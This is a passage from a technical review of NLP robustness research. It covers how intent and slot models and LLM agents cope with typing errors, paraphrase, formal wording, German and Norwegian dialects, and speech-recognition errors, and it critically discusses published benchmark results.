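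Training on altered utterances works most convincingly for misspellings. Misspellings hardly affected intent recognition but lowered slot F1 by about 9 points on ATIS and 5 on SNIPS. The drop was larger for times of day such as "nite" than for days of the week such as "suntday". Training on keyboard errors alone brought slot F1 back to 94.6 on ATIS and 94.9 on SNIPS, within about a point and a half of the scores for correctly spelt text. The test errors came from real people, so the model had learned more than the error patterns of the program that generated its training data.

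The model made basic errors with punctuation. Given "to Pittsburgh .", it labelled the full stop as a city as well. Given "Columbus, Ohio", it missed both the city and the state. ATIS training utterances have no punctuation, so the model had never seen a comma next to a place name. Training on a few thousand examples fixed most of these errors, and slot F1 rose from 87.8 to 94.4.

### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

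Training on one kind of noise often helped with another, which Sengupta and colleagues call cross-noise robustness transfer. If this holds in general, it matters a great deal in practice, because nobody can predict every odd thing users will type. In their clearest case, training on synonyms raised ATIS intent accuracy on paraphrases from 77.8 to 91.0.

The rest of their results on those two tests put that number in context.

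| Altered copies in training | ATIS intent accuracy on paraphrases | ATIS intent accuracy on synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Word forms | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Abbreviations | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Capitals | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| Misspellings | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| Punctuation | 87.5 | 85.6 |
| Synonyms | 91.0 | 90.5 |
| Paraphrases | 91.4 | 91.8 |

Synonyms should help with paraphrases, since a paraphrase often replaces a word like "flight". Adding full stops and commas raised accuracy on paraphrases by almost 10 points, which is much harder to explain. One possible explanation is that any alteration weakens the link between a single word and an intent. If the training data contains "flight", "FLIGHT" and "flihgt", the model can no longer rely on one word and has to use the words around it.

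The other possibility is that the starting score was unusually low. The same three researchers published an earlier version of the study at a workshop, *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021). It reports 90.9 percent for the model trained without altered copies on what appear to be the same 217 paraphrases, compared with 77.8 in the full paper. For synonyms, the workshop figure is 57.6, compared with 76.8 in the full paper. The scores for capitals and abbreviations differ by only about a point.

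Both sets of scores are averages of three training runs, so a gap of 13 or 19 points is surprising. A model that relies on a few telltale words will succeed or fail depending on which words it learned, and those could vary a lot between training runs. Whatever the reason, the supposed gain on paraphrases from training on synonyms is about as large as the difference between two versions of the same baseline. The evidence that training on synonyms improves scores on the synonym test is stronger, since the final score is about 90 in both versions.

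The discrepancy also explains why the full paper describes training on paraphrases as giving results comparable to the baseline. That was true in the workshop version, where the score went from 90.9 to 90.5, but in the full paper it rose from 77.8 to 91.4.

Transfer is better understood for punctuation. Training on back-translated sentences raised slot F1 on punctuated ATIS utterances from 87.8 to 93.1, almost as much as training on punctuated sentences did (93.5). The translation software had added commas and full stops to the paraphrases, so training on them also meant training on punctuation.

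Sengupta and colleagues describe capitals as the one exception to the general pattern, unrelated to all the other kinds of noise and not helped by training on any of them. Their SNIPS results fit this claim, since slot F1 under capitals was 5.0 without altered copies and 5.1 after training on misspellings. Their ATIS results don't, because training on misspellings raised slot F1 under capitals from 22.7 to 50.1, and training on abbreviations raised it to 36.2.

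This fits the word-piece explanation fairly well. Misspellings and abbreviations also break words into fragments, so training on them gives a model some practice at labelling fragments. ATIS probably gains more because its slots are more predictable. Its test set has 288 different slot values, most of them such things as cities, days and airlines, while the smaller SNIPS test set has 1,571, including song titles and restaurant names. A model that can't recognise the words in a flight query can still guess that whatever follows the second preposition is a city.

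A slot F1 of 50 is still too low for a product, and training directly on capitals gives 94.9, so the paper's advice holds even if the claim behind it is too strong.

Sengupta and colleagues also point out that training on the matching kind of noise gave the best score in only five of 26 comparisons. The count shows that training on a mixture seldom does worse than training on the matching kind alone. It isn't strong evidence for transfer between kinds of noise, because the alternatives included mixtures that contained the matching kind along with all the others.

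### Travel slang and other things the rules missed

Abbreviations remained a problem on ATIS even after training on altered utterances. Intent accuracy on abbreviated utterances was 85.5 percent without altered copies in the training data, 88.2 percent with abbreviations added and 89.2 percent with the tuned mixture. Accuracy on the same utterances written out in full was 97.9 percent. On SNIPS, training closed the gap completely.

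The difference arose because the training copies covered 74 percent of the abbreviations in the SNIPS test but only 40 percent of those in the ATIS test. The staff who altered the two datasets used general abbreviations in SNIPS, such as "@" for "at", and travel slang in ATIS, such as "tix" for "tickets". The training copies drew on a list of common abbreviations and a rule that drops vowels. That rule turns "people" into "ppl" but cannot turn "tickets" into "tix".

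BERT's original training text probably contained "@" many times and "tix" hardly ever, so ATIS was at a disadvantage both before and after training on the altered copies. A company could presumably fix much of this by collecting the abbreviations its customers use, which the rules can't supply.

Slot F1 on the abbreviated ATIS utterances recovered much better, from 78.0 to 92.0. The staff had left the slot values unchanged, so shortening the surrounding words was enough to make the model mislabel a city or a date. In a flight query, a small word such as "to" or "from" marks a city as the destination or the departure point, and writing "2" for "to" removes that clue until the model has learned the abbreviation.

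Scores on synonyms and paraphrases also stayed about five points below those on their clean versions for ATIS intents, partly because the thesaurus suggested different words from the ones people chose. Swapping in words from a thesaurus can also leave a copy with the wrong label, for instance when "flight" replaces "plane" in "what kind of plane is that". Choosing the most fluent candidate wouldn't catch this.

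### Refinements that added little

Making altered copies of the training utterances for every new task is tedious, so Krone and colleagues tried putting misspellings into a language model's general training once and reusing that model for any task. They continued BERT's training on books and Wikipedia for 9,500 steps with 5 percent of the words misspelt. In the full paper, this raised slot F1 on misspelt ATIS utterances from 86.5 to 86.8. Training on altered copies of the task's own utterances raised it to 94.6, and combining the two methods gave 94.5.

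The comparison was uneven because 5 percent of words were misspelled in the general training and 20 percent in the altered copies. But the general training did so much worse that a different rate seems unlikely to have closed the gap. A model trained on an encyclopedia containing "flithts" still has to learn how to interpret the word in a flight query.

In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) trained a multilingual model on English flight queries and tested it on translations into languages such as German and Hindi, for which it had no labelled examples. They added errors to the requests, taken from Wikipedia's edit history by comparing sentences before and after an editor corrected them. In Spanish, for instance, "del" made up 52 percent of the mistaken replacements for "de".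 The team dropped Chinese and Japanese because language experts judged fewer than 95 percent of the altered requests in those languages to be realistic.

For the general training they used pairs of sentences, one with errors and one corrected, and added a penalty that pushed the model to represent both in nearly the same way. The slot F1 scores on misspelt flight queries, averaged over the languages and five training runs, were:

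| Training | Slot F1 |
|---|---|
| English flight queries only | 62.3 |
| plus general training on text with errors | 67.5 |
| plus altered English flight queries instead | 74.6 |
| plus general training on error pairs and altered English queries | 80.7 |

Here general training on errors added 5 points by itself and 6 on top of the altered copies. The extra penalty did almost nothing: the score was 67.47 without it and 67.45 with it. The outcome probably differs because the Wikipedia text, unlike the altered English copies, can show the model what Hindi typing errors look like. It is a little surprising that the English copies helped as much as they did.

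The same combination also raised slot F1 on correctly spelt queries, from 71.5 to 84.1, and Cooper Stickland and colleagues conclude that it mostly made the model better in general. But the gap between correctly spelt and misspelt queries did shrink, from 9.2 points to 3.4.

In English, Sengupta and colleagues tried to address the word-piece problem directly by splitting words at random during training, to expose the model to fragments without simulating any particular kind of error. "Fly" stayed whole two thirds of the time and otherwise became "f" and "ly", or "f", "l" and "y". On ATIS, this raised intent accuracy by 2.6 points and slot F1 by 2.3 on average, but it lowered both on SNIPS. Combining it with the tuned mixture slightly reduced slot F1 on both datasets.

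The one good result was on abbreviated ATIS utterances, where random splitting plus the mixture gave the highest intent accuracy, 91.6% against 89.2% for the mixture alone. The test had 99 utterances, so the difference is two or three requests.

They also tried logit pairing, which penalises the model for giving different outputs to an utterance and its altered copy, but it didn't beat the mixture either. Using all three methods together raised training time on ATIS from 57 to 207 minutes and lowered average scores. Apparently the model learns roughly the same thing from each method, so the others add little once it has seen enough altered copies.

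### Open-weight language models in 2026

BERT-based models need labelled examples for every intent. Many developers now avoid this by giving a general language model a list of intents and the user's message. In July 2026, Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 such models, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The models had between 135 million and 9 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. None received examples or further training on the main datasets, so the results measure the robustness the models already had.

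The noise tests used 500 requests from MASSIVE, a set of voice-assistant commands with 60 intents. The reported effects are for the 28 models that got more than 30 percent of the unaltered requests right.

| Alteration | Average loss of accuracy, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case throughout | 0.0 | 0.0 for every model |
| Punctuation removed | −0.2 (a slight gain) | −1.9 to 0.8 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 2.2 | up to 6.4 |
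| Typing errors | – | 1.3 to 25.9 |

The top two rows are much less reassuring than they look, because the requests in Hugging Face's copy of the English MASSIVE data are already in lower case and have little punctuation apart from apostrophes. Two examples are "wake me up at nine am on friday" and "play daft punk". Converting them to lower case changes nothing, which would explain why every model lost exactly 0.0 points. The test did not include capitals, the change that had broken BERT. Larger models have read plenty of text in capitals and may well handle it, but these results don't show whether they do.

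When requests contained typing errors, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 6.9 and Qwen2-7B-Instruct lost 11.7. A DeepSeek model of similar size lost 25.9, half its original score. The test's limit of 20 tokens, or word pieces, per answer may have contributed to that loss. The DeepSeek models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a smaller one scored zero on the unaltered requests because it reached the limit.

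Accuracy on unaltered requests did not predict these losses. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best score on those requests, 71.8 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4 percent. With typing errors, they would score about 60 and 61 percent. A developer who chose between them using unaltered requests would see a gap of more than nine points that disappears when users mistype.

Ganesh and colleagues generated the typing errors only once, with a single random seed, the number that determines which letters the program changes. Another seed could give somewhat different losses, and 1.3 points is only six or seven requests out of 500. Some evidence from a different task suggests the seed matters little. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its whole test of Korean exam questions with two more seeds. The average score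 moved by at most 0.07 points, and the largest spread in any single condition was 0.57. So chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 1.3 and 25.9, though it could easily change the ranking of models that are a point or two apart.

Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem of typing errors either. The Korean study also tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Like the smaller models, both lost more accuracy when individual letters within a syllable were wrong than when spaces were missing. *LANTERN* (2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in English, fell steadily as the rate of typing errors rose, and that larger models were not reliably more robust.

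SNIPS is now too easy to separate these models. Without any training examples, 32 of the 41 scored above 80 percent on it. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4 percent on SNIPS and 25 percent on MASSIVE. SNIPS has only seven intents, and they are so different that a model can often identify the right one from a word or two. That is probably also why synonyms and paraphrases did not hurt BERT's performance on SNIPS as they did on ATIS.

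A tool-calling agent needs to make the right function call even when the request is misspelt. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes misspelt requests, such as "Pleas tell me teh definiton of teh word 'hello'", and uses a judge to check that the errors haven't changed the correct call. In another example, a patient wants to record a blood pressure reading under user number 12345, and the errors are in "recored" and "presure". The intended words are easy to recover. If the patient had typed 12354, the agent would have a valid number and no sign of a mistake, so training on misspelt requests would not help it find the right record.

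## Rewording, informal style and dialect

A misspelt word usually still resembles the intended one, but rewording replaces it with different words. For example, "put all alarms on a break" lacks the key word "pause" from "put all alarms on pause". Informal style and dialect also change the wording, and often the grammar that helps a slot filler tell one detail from another.

### Paraphrases that broke the model

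The harshest figures on rewording come from Einolghozati and colleagues, the Facebook team that back-translated alarm and weather requests. They wanted a test of only rewordings that cause trouble. From about 7,000 test requests, they produced up to five rewordings each with four generators. Three were translation systems, two going through Czech and one through Spanish. The fourth was a noisy autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and rebuilds the sentence from them. Adding random noise to the numbers changes the rebuilt sentence.

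The team then ran its trained model on every rewording and kept only those that changed the predicted intent. For example, "Restart alarm for school" became "reboot the alarm for school". Two people labelled each remaining sentence, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded any that were meaningless or ambiguous. The model's answer counted as correct only if the intent and every slot were right.

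| Model | Unaltered | Czech, public system | Czech, Facebook system | Spanish | Autoencoder | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 87.1 | 28.4 | 34.2 | 21.4 | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| Five such models combined | 88.2 | 31.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 35.4 | 31.2 |
| Spanish copies added | 86.8 | 36.0 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| Czech copies added | 86.8 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
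| Both added | 86.4 | 37.1 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 40.3 |
| Both, plus logit pairing | 83.6 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 42.5 | 32.6 | 41.3 |

The first model scores above zero because a changed prediction is sometimes right, for example when the rewording really does ask for something else.

Adding back-translated copies to the training data raised the average from 29.2 to 40.3 but lowered the score on unaltered requests by 0.7 points. The gains were largest when the copies came from the same translation system and language as the test. Czech copies raised the score on the matching Czech test by 16.5 points and on the Spanish test by 10.6. Scores on the autoencoder's sentences, which resembled none of the copies, rose by only 3 to 5 points.

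Most of the 11-point gain looks real, though some of it may be luck. The team picked these sentences because one particular model got them wrong, so any other model might do a little better on them by chance. As a rough check, the combined model, which pools five models that differ only in random details of training, scored just 2 points higher than the first model. The improved system still failed on three in five of these sentences.

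### Logit pairing and its price

Logit pairing uses the same paraphrases differently. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives each possible answer before it turns them into probabilities. The method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a sentence and its paraphrase get different logits:

penalty = (λ / *P*) × Σ [ L(*I*, *I*′) + Σ L(*S*, *S*′) ]

The outer sum runs over the *P* pairs of sentence and paraphrase. *I* and *I*′ are the intent logits for the two sentences, *S* and *S*′ are the logits for each slot they share, and L is the mean squared difference. The team set the weight λ to 0.01 and also paired paraphrases of the same sentence with each other.

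Suppose the model chooses between pausing, cancelling and snoozing an alarm. It gives "put all alarms on pause" the logits 4, 1 and 0, and "put all alarms on a break" the logits 1, 3 and 0. The mean squared difference is (9 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4.33, which adds 0.043 to the loss after weighting. Training can reduce this penalty by moving either set of logits towards the other. The penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the model has to learn that from the ordinary loss on labelled sentences.

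Adding logit pairing to augmentation raised the average on the hard sentences from 40.3 to 41.3 but lowered accuracy on unaltered requests by 2.8 points. It also removed the benefit of augmentation on the autoencoder's sentences, where the score fell from 36.0 back to 32.6.

Either trade is worthwhile only if real users write sentences this hard often enough. Augmentation gains 11.1 points on hard sentences and loses 0.7 on ordinary ones, so it helps overall once hard sentences make up about 6 percent of requests. Adding logit pairing would help overall only if they made up about 74 percent. Einolghozati and colleagues filtered for hard sentences because they expected them to be rare.

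They suspect that pairing stops the model from using weak clues, which go with an intent only some of the time but still help on ordinary requests. Consistent with that idea, when they paired different training sentences that had the same intent and slots, instead of paraphrases, accuracy fell to 84.9 on unaltered requests and 25.3 on the hard ones. Bad paraphrases may also contribute, since pairing "are the roads icy" with "are the roads snowy" teaches the model to treat two different questions alike.

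### Why other tests find paraphrase almost harmless

Other researchers report much smaller losses. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands, paraphrases written by Amazon staff left BERT's intent accuracy unchanged but lowered its slot F1 by about 2 points. In CoCo, a test of dialogue state trackers, the loss from paraphrase was at most 2 points.

Those tests include every paraphrase, whereas the Facebook test includes only the ones that changed the model's answer. If one paraphrase in 20 changes the answer, and the model handles the other 19 as well as ordinary requests, its accuracy over all 20 would be 0.95 × 87.1 + 0.05 × 29.2 = 84.2 percent. The same model would lose 3 points on a test that includes every paraphrase and 58 on the Facebook test.

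The unfiltered figure better indicates how often users will encounter errors, but the filtered test is better for comparing remedies because an unfiltered one contains few errors to fix. However, a filtered test puts the model used to select its sentences at a disadvantage, which can distort comparisons between models.

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a newer benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two commercial models reworded each question, and Llama-3.1-8B answered each of the three wordings eight times with the options in different orders. Choi kept a question only if Llama got all eight right for one or two of the wordings but not for all three, which left 10,274 of 31,610 questions. Llama-3.1-8B then had the least consistent answers of the ten models tested, partly because the filter selected questions it had answered inconsistently.

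Choi also trained small models to restate a question, write a paraphrase and check that their answer stayed the same. On general knowledge questions, the typical spread in Llama's accuracy across the three wordings fell from about 22 points to 16, and its accuracy rose from 78.1 to 79.8 percent. On maths questions the spread fell from 26 points to 20, but accuracy dropped from 73.8 to 68.5 percent. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is perfectly consistent, so this training, like logit pairing, can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate.

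### How people write to chatbots

Companies that build chatbots often have years of transcripts of customers writing to human staff. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) of Amazon asked whether people write to chatbots the same way. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate customers' messages from 1 to 5 on six features.

Messages to human agents scored 5.3 percent higher for grammar, 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 1.4 percent higher for variety of vocabulary than messages to chatbots. The messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were. People seem to give chatbots the same information but word it less carefully.

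To test whether training could prepare a model for this, Zhang and Yu took 13,000 opening messages that customers had sent to human agents, each labelled with an intent, and had Claude rewrite every message in a terse style and a formal style. In their example, a polite request for help finding flights and hotels in Paris next month became "paris next month. flights hotels?" in the terse style. The formal version opened with "Good afternoon!" and ended with thanks. Zhang and Yu then trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on different selections of these messages and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots.

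| Training messages | Change in intent accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals only | baseline |
| Terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Formal rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Originals, terse and formal together | +2.9% |
| Originals only, with the user's message rewritten at run time | −1.9% |

The paper reports relative changes because Amazon's privacy rules kept the actual accuracies out of it. If the baseline were 80 percent, a 2.9 percent gain would mean about 31 more correct messages out of 1,357. Zhang and Yu mark only the 2.9 percent gain as statistically significant.

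The terse rewrites hurt performance when used alone, which is surprising because they were meant to resemble the test messages. One reason may be that they were too terse. The next table compares each kind of message with the originals sent to human agents.

| Feature | Real messages to chatbots | Terse rewrites | Formal rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −5% | −16% | +57% |
| Politeness | −13% | −19% | +68% |
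| Variety of vocabulary | −1% | −13% | +48% |

The terse rewrites changed grammar three times as much as real chatbot users do, and vocabulary about nine times as much. The original messages were closer to the test messages than these imitations were.

Style may not have been the main problem, however. The formal rewrites moved the style a long way in the wrong direction, yet did slightly less harm than the terse ones. Both sets replaced 13,000 real messages with synthetic ones. A rewrite can blur the difference between similar intents, and the model then learns from the blurred message under its original label. Zhang and Yu instead blame the narrow range of styles in each set, which is also possible.

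The experiment can't settle this, because nobody trained a model on the originals plus only the terse rewrites. The combined set was also up to three times larger than the others, so some of its advantage may come from size. The mix also seems to have been uneven. Equal parts would have raised the average grammar score by about 14 percent over the originals, but the reported rise is 35 percent, which would require formal rewrites to make up well over half of the set. It is therefore hard to credit the gain to any particular style.

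Run-time rewriting changes the user's message instead of the model. If a message scored 2 or lower on grammar, politeness or vocabulary, Claude rewrote it in the style of a randomly chosen message to a human agent. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percent, although the rewritten messages looked more like the training data. Zhang and Yu suggest that rewriting can lose subtle signs of what the user wants. Mistral-7B could presumably handle most terse messages already, so there was little for rewriting to fix and many chances for it to introduce errors.

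### Formal and indirect requests to email agents

Tool-calling agents seem to have the opposite problem with style. In *Lost in the Request* (October 2026), Chen, Dutt and colleagues reworded tasks for email assistants while keeping the names, dates and correct result the same. A program and a language model checked each rewording. Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 120 and agreed completely on whether the request had stayed the same.

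The table shows the change in score, in points, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. EnronQA consists of questions about a user's stored email, ToolTalk consists of conversations in which the agent must call the right functions, and WorkBench checks the state of the mailbox and other software after each task. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Wording | EnronQA (92.8 unaltered) | ToolTalk (52.7 unaltered) | WorkBench (90.7 unaltered) |
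|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Long-winded | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Plain but shorter | 0.0 | −9.0* | +4.1 |

The change in the last row was meant as a harmless control, but scores on ToolTalk still fell 9 points. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so losses of about that size there may be due to chance. The losses for indirect and formal requests are clearly larger.

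Casual wording did no significant harm on any of the three tests, but formal wording did, perhaps because of where it puts the verb. "Forward this to Dana" starts with the verb, while "I would be grateful if you could forward this to Dana" puts it in a subordinate clause. An indirect request may omit the verb, as when a user writes only that Dana hasn't seen the message yet. Chen and colleagues ran a grammar parser over the rewordings and found that indirect requests dropped the original main verb in 16 to 40 percent of cases. Formal requests usually kept it but often moved it into a subordinate clause.

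The agents mostly failed by doing too little. With formal wording, the share of WorkBench tasks in which the agent called no function rose from 0.4 to 12.2 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Unwanted changes to the mailbox and other software fell from 8.9 to 4.8 percent. With indirect wording, the agent usually did act, but its calls matched the required ones less closely. A user might not notice either failure, since an agent can reply fluently without having sent the message.

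Indirect requests also lowered the scores of the two other models tested on ToolTalk, by 19.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 14.3 for Kimi K2.6. Formal requests lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by 16.7 points and Kimi's by only 3.5, so sensitivity to formal phrasing may depend on how a developer trained the model.

Chen and colleagues did not test training as a remedy, but one of their results suggests a fix in the search step. When the assistant searched the mailbox by matching words, long-winded requests lowered its EnronQA score by 26 points, because the padding pushed the right email out of the search results. A search model that had learned which words matter reduced that loss to about 3 points. Training the language model on long-winded requests would have done little to bring the missing email back into the results.

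### Colloquial German

Dialect can change a sentence's grammar without changing most of its words. To isolate this effect, *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (Artemova, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) uses 18 rules, drawn from more than thirty linguistic studies, to turn Standard German into colloquial forms. Some of these forms are common throughout the German-speaking area, and others are regional.

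| Change | Standard German | Colloquial form |
|---|---|---|
| Article before a name | Franz Kafka | der Franz Kafka ("the Franz Kafka") |
| Family name first | Franz Kafka | Kafka Franz |
| Command with "do" | räum auf ("tidy up") | tu aufräumen ("do tidy up") |
| Different preposition | nach München ("to Munich") | auf München |
| Ongoing action | ich koche Suppe ("I cook soup") | ich bin Suppe am kochen |

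Two native speakers rated 200 altered sentences for fluency, averaging 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5. They disagreed most about a regional verb order, "will kommen" instead of "kommen will", which one scored 5 and the other, who had not known the construction before the study, scored 1. Judging whether dialect sentences are realistic is harder than judging typing errors, because few people know more than a couple of dialects well.

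Artemova and colleagues trained six multilingual models on English requests from four datasets and tested them on German ones. They also tested the models on English requests altered by a published set of 118 rules to imitate urban African American English. On unaltered German, the models averaged 76.4 percent intent accuracy and a slot F1 of 69.4. The table shows how many points they lost on the altered requests.

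| Test | Intent accuracy lost | Slot F1 lost |
|---|---|---|
| German, one rule at a time | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| German, all 18 rules together | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| English, one rule at a time | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| English, all rules together | 2.5 | 49.4 |

The models usually still recognised what the user wanted to do but often mislabelled the details. Given "Merkel Angela", they tended to label two people instead of one. A changed preposition led them to choose the wrong type of slot, which hurt performance most on flight queries. They also tended to label the extra verb in "ich bin Suppe am kochen" as a slot.

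The losses with every rule applied are a worst case, since no dialect has all 18 features. The English slot loss is so large that some of it may come from the test itself. A rule that inserts or moves words must also move the slot labels, and any error in moving them counts as the model's mistake.

Training on standard German requests cut the slot loss from about 21 points to 6 on the three datasets that had such data, but it didn't reduce the intent loss. Much of the apparent dialect problem with slots therefore came from training the models on the task in English, with too little exposure to how German marks slots. A developer in that position should collect standard-language examples before imitating any dialect.

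The same set of English rules also lowered the email agents' scores. Chen and colleagues used it to imitate four varieties of English at full strength, again a deliberate worst case. On ToolTalk, the Indian English version lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 14.7 points and the Singapore version lowered it by 8.7, while the Black South African version did not lower it. All four lowered accuracy on EnronQA by 2.6 to 3.9 points.

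### Real dialect data or altered copies: Norwegian and Bavarian

Real dialect data helps more than altered copies on some tasks but not others, judging by one team's results in the VarDial workshop's 2025 competition on finding intents and slots in Norwegian dialects. For *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?*, Blaschke, Körner and Plank (2025) had 43,000 English requests to a digital assistant, a machine translation of them into Bokmål (one of the two written standards of Norwegian), and 2,970 requests written by translators, mostly in dialect. The table shows results for mDeBERTa, a multilingual model, on 5,500 test requests.

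| Training data | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 43,000 English requests | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| The same, machine-translated | 96.7 | 55.2 |
| Machine-translated, with spelling noise in 20% of words | 97.5 | 55.5 |
| 2,970 hand-translated requests, mostly dialect | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Layers from the English and dialect models combined | 96.4 | 84.9 |

Training on translated copies worked best for recognizing intents, and adding spelling noise helped a little more. The noise was a letter deleted or inserted in a fifth of the words, with no attempt to imitate a real dialect. Spelling varies a lot in written dialect because it has no official standard, so some training on unusual spellings is useful even when they don't match real dialect spellings.

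For slots, training on 2,970 dialect requests scored 28 points higher than training on 43,000 translated ones, mainly because of errors in the translated data's labels. The program that translated each request also had to mark where each slot value began and ended in the translation, and it often got these boundaries wrong. On a lenient score that accepts partly overlapping slot values, the translated data did about as well as the rest. Machine translation thus has the same labelling problem as back-translation, on a larger scale.

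The dialect set was also narrower than its size suggests. It held 300 different requests, each in up to 11 versions, and lacked one intent and one slot type that appeared in the test. NorBERT, a Norwegian-only model, did worse on slots with this set (76.8) than with the English data (79.7). Each sentence of real dialect data helped a great deal, but 300 requests can't cover everything users ask for.

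Blaschke and colleagues got the best slot scores by combining the first two of mDeBERTa's 12 layers from a model trained on dialect with the other ten from a model trained on English. Early layers probably deal more with the form of words and later ones with the task, so the combined model could process dialect and still use what had been learned from 43,000 English requests. Resetting the first two layers of the English model to their state before task training raised its slot F1 on Norwegian development data by 3 points, so training on English requests had apparently made those layers worse at processing Norwegian.

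The other way to use real dialect text is to train the model on a different task for which labelled dialect data exists. Krückl, Blaschke and Plank (2025), in *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks*, did this with several Bavarian dialects. Their best approach raised intent accuracy by 5.1 points and slot F1 by 8.4, and the most helpful task was finding names in Bavarian text. In the Norwegian study the same task added at most half a point. The only Norwegian texts with labelled names were in the standard written language, which may explain the difference, although the Norwegian scores were also higher to begin with.

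### Dialect in speech

Most people speak their dialect far more than they write it. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) compares three ways of classifying requests in Bavarian with models trained only on Standard German.

Text models averaged 81.8 percent on written German requests and 58.8 percent on the same requests in written Bavarian. When they classified transcripts of spoken Bavarian made by Whisper large-v3, a strong speech recogniser from OpenAI, they averaged 61.4 percent. With weaker recognisers they scored as low as 42 percent. A model that classified the Bavarian audio directly, built from the same Whisper recogniser and trained on German recordings, reached 72.5 percent. One person recorded all the Bavarian test requests, so results for other speakers could differ.

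The transcripts helped because Whisper tends to write dialect as Standard German. A separate test of classifying Swiss German sentences by topic showed this most clearly. Whisper large-v3's transcripts had a word error rate of 24 percent against a Standard German version of the sentences and 75 percent against the Swiss spelling. Text models classified 52.7 percent of the transcribed sentences correctly, compared with 43.7 percent for written Swiss German and 54.0 percent for Standard German.

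Converting the user's words into the style of the training data worked for Swiss German but failed for Amazon's chatbot messages, probably because the classifiers differed in how well they handled the original wording. A model trained on German has trouble with "vili Dienschtä" for "viele Dienste" (many services), so translation helps it even if some meaning is lost. A model that already handles "flights hotels?" gains much less from conversion and risks the same loss of meaning.

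A model can also learn to convert dialect into standard language itself. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) had a language model write dialect sentences and a standard-language speech synthesiser read them aloud, so they needed no recordings of dialect speakers. They tested translation of spoken dialect into English rather than dialogue. Adding this speech to the training data raised the score for Japanese from 25.4 to 26.2 and for German from 31.6 to 32.5. Having the model also write out the standard-language version during training raised Japanese to 28.3, a larger gain than the synthetic speech alone had produced, and Chinese from 11.7 to 16.4.

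*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found that speech models coped better with dialect when the text models they were built on did too. Training on dialect data improved the speech models further, as did more training of the part that processes the audio.

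## Speech recognition errors and spoken hesitation

When a user phones instead of typing, the text comes from speech recognition and contains mistakes that typists rarely make. It also contains the hesitations and half-finished sentences that people leave out when they write.

### From voice to text

A speech recogniser looks for words that fit both the sound and the surrounding sentence, so its mistakes tend to sound like what the caller said.

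| What the caller said | What the recogniser wrote |
|---|---|
| in the moderate price range | in the moderate pressure engine |
| are they pet friendly | are they peck friendly |
| bring my dog along | bring my tal coel |
| 7 5 2 4 | 7 5 to 4 |

The first three examples come from conversations about visiting San Francisco, in a collection that *How Robust r u?* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) began for a competition. The last comes from a caller reading out an ID number in *SpokenWOZ* (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a collection of phone calls. Recognisers can also run words together, so that "for 3 people" becomes "free people" and the number disappears. Many write "twenty forty five" where the training data has "20:45", and their raw output has no capitals or punctuation.

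The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

"A hotel in the moderate price range" has seven words, so transcribing "price range" as "pressure engine" gives a word error rate of 2/7, or 29 percent. The formula counts every word equally, so dropping an "um" raises the rate as much as getting one word of the hotel's name wrong.

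Even a perfect transcript would differ from typed text, because people plan their sentences while speaking them. *TOD-DA* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the resulting disfluencies into four types, illustrated here with a train request.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | a train to, uh, Cambridge |
| Repetition | a train to, to Cambridge |
| Restart | I just, I'm looking for a train to Cambridge |
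| Repair | a train to Oxford, no, Cambridge |

A model can learn to skip "uh" and a repeated "to". Repairs, in which speakers correct themselves, are harder. In "to Oxford, no, to Cambridge", the model has to discard Oxford even though it is a valid destination.

### Why names matter most

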